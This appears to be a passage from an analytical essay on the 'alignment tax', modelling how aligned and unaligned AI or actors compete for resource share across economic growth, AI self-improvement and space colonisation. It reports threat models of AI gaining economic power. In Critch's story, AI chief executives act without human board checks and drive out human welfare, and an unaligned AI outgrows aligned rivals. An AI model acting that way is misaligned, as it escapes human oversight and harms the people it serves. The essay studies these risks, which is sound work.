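Trade changes this because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it if they traded with one another. A country or bloc needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country can make advanced computer chips alone. But the harm might be brief in a fast-growing economy, and the leader could reduce it by withdrawing gradually.

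Forethought is less sure about the effect of copying, because followers can grow quickly by adopting technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

An unaligned AI that ran ordinary businesses would share in everyone else's growth by trading with them and copying their inventions. Which side gained resource share would then depend on the alignment tax. If the aligned side could identify the unaligned AI's businesses, it could refuse to trade with them and keep new technology from them. If it were cut off in this way with only 1% of the world's resources, the unaligned AI would probably grow very slowly. A large lead therefore helps the aligned side much more when it can identify its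 rivals.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) also found that an early lead in AI can either fade or become permanent. He simulated competition between two economies under thousands of assumptions. In some cases, the follower caught up by copying. In others, the leader's advantage kept growing even without an intelligence explosion, because using AI widely produced data that improved it and profits that paid for more hardware. Followers did better if they responded early. Since the model assumes that countries can deploy AI reliably and leaves out misalignment, it is more useful for judging how long a lead lasts than for estimating the alignment tax.

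### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's published estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under closer direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was done fully autonomously.

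In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only about 35% faster. Claude probably speeds up the rest too, but the index doesn't show by how much. Anthropic also compiles the index itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

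Other figures have the same limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. Writing code to carry out a plan is the kind of work junior staff do, while senior staff decide which problems are worth solving. An AI that designed its own successor would have to do both.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how far AI is from accelerating its own progress without more researchers or computers. (This is Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and the paper is unrelated to the one on Anthropic's classifiers.) Better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if each trip around this loop produces a bigger proportional improvement than the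 last. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort effectively increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated the third number at 6.5. The second number must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

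The actual gain per point seems to be smaller than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive.

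Cunningham and his co-authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, because it asked few people, its questions were coarse and staff find it hard to judge their own productivity. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

The threshold is no more certain than the survey. The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year covers only the first stage of training. The paper also cites an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, and the 9% gain would then be enough to reach it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by AI for coding had grown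 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also stop early if AI runs short of data or of computers for experiments, or if it speeds up only some parts of research. A program that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double its speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a self-amplifying period can end when further progress becomes harder, and that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself at all. The aligned share depends on the amount of growth, whatever its cause. If a burst multiplies unaligned resources by ten during a 20% tax, it adds 0.46 to the cumulative penalty and nothing more after it ends.

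Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow tasks such as coding and mathematics before most economically useful work. That would keep physical growth slow for a while, which would help the aligned side if safety researchers use the time well. But OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

Anthropic's use of compute gives one small sign of how the two kinds of research compare. Mint reports that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the company's computing power for all AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. However, this was a single week at one company, and compute doesn't measure progress.

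### How far growth can go

Growth can't continue forever. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times as much. Growing until we used all of that output would take about 45 doublings, which is an increase of about 31 in natural-log units. A constant tax τ would add about 31τ to the cumulative penalty, however long the growth took.

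| Constant alignment tax | Cumulative penalty | Final share, starting from 99% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 99.0% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.31 | 98.6% | 42% |
| 6% | 1.9 | 94% | 13% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 82% | 4% |
| 20% | 6.2 | 17% | 0.2% |

A permanent 1% tax would eventually take everything if growth never ended, but with the ceiling on growth it takes less than half a percentage point from an aligned side that starts with 99%. Any permanent tax up to about 2.3% would leave that side with at least 98%. The ceiling helps much less against a 10% or 20% tax, and an evenly matched aligned side would lose nearly everything to either.

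The table assumes that unaligned resources grow by 31 log units. If total resources grow by 31 log units instead, unaligned resources grow slightly more because their share rises. This makes almost no difference at a 1% tax, but at 10% the aligned side would end with 77% of resources instead of 82%.

Even after energy use reaches its limit, better technology could get more out of the same energy, allowing further growth and further loss. Forethought expects technology to reach a limit too, after which countries that had fallen behind could catch up by copying. A leader could prevent this by taking the solar system's energy while it was still ahead. If countries divided that energy in proportion to their economies, a temporary lead would become permanent. If the first to arrive could take nearly all of it, even a modest lead would be enough to do so, and the table would be a poor guide to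 the loss. Forethought leaves open which of these is more likely.

### Racing across the universe

Other stars allow more growth, but distance limits how fast anyone can reach them. Carl Shulman considered this in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like those Joe Carlsmith described more than a decade later, only want to expand as fast as possible.

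Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast. They could use nearly all their resources for expansion until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then start making happy lives. Their self-copying space probes would need a few extra instructions for this, but these might add only a billionth to the data each probe already carried for navigation and manufacturing. Since the data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, he estimated that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion.

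By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Collisions and differences in the distances between stars would matter more, as would a two-week delay before launch.

This argument depends on the reachable universe being limited. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving away too fast for anyone to catch, and only those within a few billion light years are potentially reachable. Probes would therefore run out of new galaxies to claim before a speed difference of a trillionth gives the faster ones a significant lead. If there were endless unclaimed galaxies in every direction, Shulman wrote, any speed penalty would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

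A finite universe also limits how much the Locusts gain from waste. They might burn whole star systems to go slightly faster, and the Eudaimonians might have to burn some too at first. But extra speed would matter less as the reachable galaxies filled up, so the Eudaimonians could stop, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work for those who controlled a large part of the original frontier and were patient enough. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star system for their own purposes only after it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is different from finding a human with that much patience.

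Another commenter pointed out that probes might change their goals as they copied themselves, or have to use all their resources to defend what they had settled. Shulman had already argued that such changes would be far rarer than mutations in living things, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. He also thought the distances between stars would help with defence, and that settlers who couldn't protect their resources for long could at least use them quickly.

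Shulman's trillionth is the loss from carrying good values into space, assuming somebody already knows how to build a probe that keeps them. It doesn't include the time and resources needed to learn how to build one and check that it works. If people launched their probes a year late because they were still checking, they would reach every galaxy a year later. That delay is about 100 times as long as the one the extra instructions would cause over 10 billion light years.

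### Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch

Christiano relied on Shulman's argument in a discussion with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Critch had written a story in which companies automate themselves, trade mostly with one another and slowly stop serving people. At first, a company's AI chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the human board. The checks slow the AI down, so the board tells it to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

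Christiano doubted that competition alone could cause this. He wrote that the loss of efficiency needed to preserve human values seemed "very small even over cosmological time". Like the Eudaimonians, people who care about human welfare can invest nearly everything now and benefit later. In his example, other people save 99% of their income while he saves 95%, and his share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is only about 31%.

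Critch agreed that "the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny", but disagreed about the early period, when several powerful groups would be competing to develop AI. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them starts to favour efficient business practices over those values. Its advantage is too small to alarm regulators. The group makes its own culture more productive, and the other culture copies its methods to keep up. Critch wrote that "when integrated over time" such advantages "are not 'tiny'".

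That argument concerns the cumulative penalty and is compatible with Christiano's view of the long run. Suppose that actors who preserve human values face a high tax during an early period of growth, then a tax of only 0.01% until they reach the Sun's output. The later tax adds less than 0.004 to the penalty, so nearly all the loss comes from the early period.

| Early tax | Growth of rivals' resources in the early period | Final share, starting from 99% | Starting from 50% |
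|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Tenfold | 98.9% | 49% |
| 2% | Thousandfold | 98.8% | 46% |
| 30% | Tenfold | 98.0% | 33% |
| 30% | Thousandfold | 92.5% | 11% |

Christiano is right about the long run in every row, and Critch is right about the early period in the last two rows. So they mostly disagree about how large the early advantage would be and how long it would last.

Christiano asked why people who wanted only power would do better than people who wanted a good future but invested just as much. One possible reason he saw was that they might be willing to use misaligned AI to get ahead. Another was that they might save nearly all of their income, while the world now saves only about 25%. If that difference lasted, it would affect growth like a 75% tax. But Christiano thought people could have quickly rising living standards while spending only a small part of their initial wealth.

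Critch answered that even people who cared about human values would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying or investing in groups that didn't. Those groups would share a simple goal and might cooperate well. Christiano accepted that copying would give the groups an advantage once they were ahead, but he still asked why they would get ahead. Critch's story depends on an early advantage, but he didn't give a figure for it.

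Shulman argued that a few governments could stop the race. The United States, its allies and China produce much of the world's output and can regulate companies. They could bear a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, and their AI advisers would warn them if the race threatened everyone's lives, provided those advisers were aligned. He conceded that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Critch estimated a chance of at least 10% that humanity would go extinct this century through a race to the bottom between cultures.

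Christiano's optimism also depended on alignment being fairly easy. He said the overhead of achieving human values was extremely low unless it turned out to be hard to make one AI do what one person wants. If that is hard, the alignment tax could be high in the period Critch worries about. One reader of their exchange suggested that they might disagree about the checks between an AI and its board. Christiano may expect these checks to become much harder as AI improves, so that an AI that needed them would already be badly misaligned. Critch may expect them to stay fairly easy but still take too long for a company in a race.

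Companies could provide some of the evidence by measuring the alignment tax each time their resources double, as well as each year. If the tax fell from 20% to 10% over two years in which resources doubled once, it would be falling quickly relative to growth in resources. If resources had doubled 20 times in those two years, the odds would already have fallen by nearly 90%.
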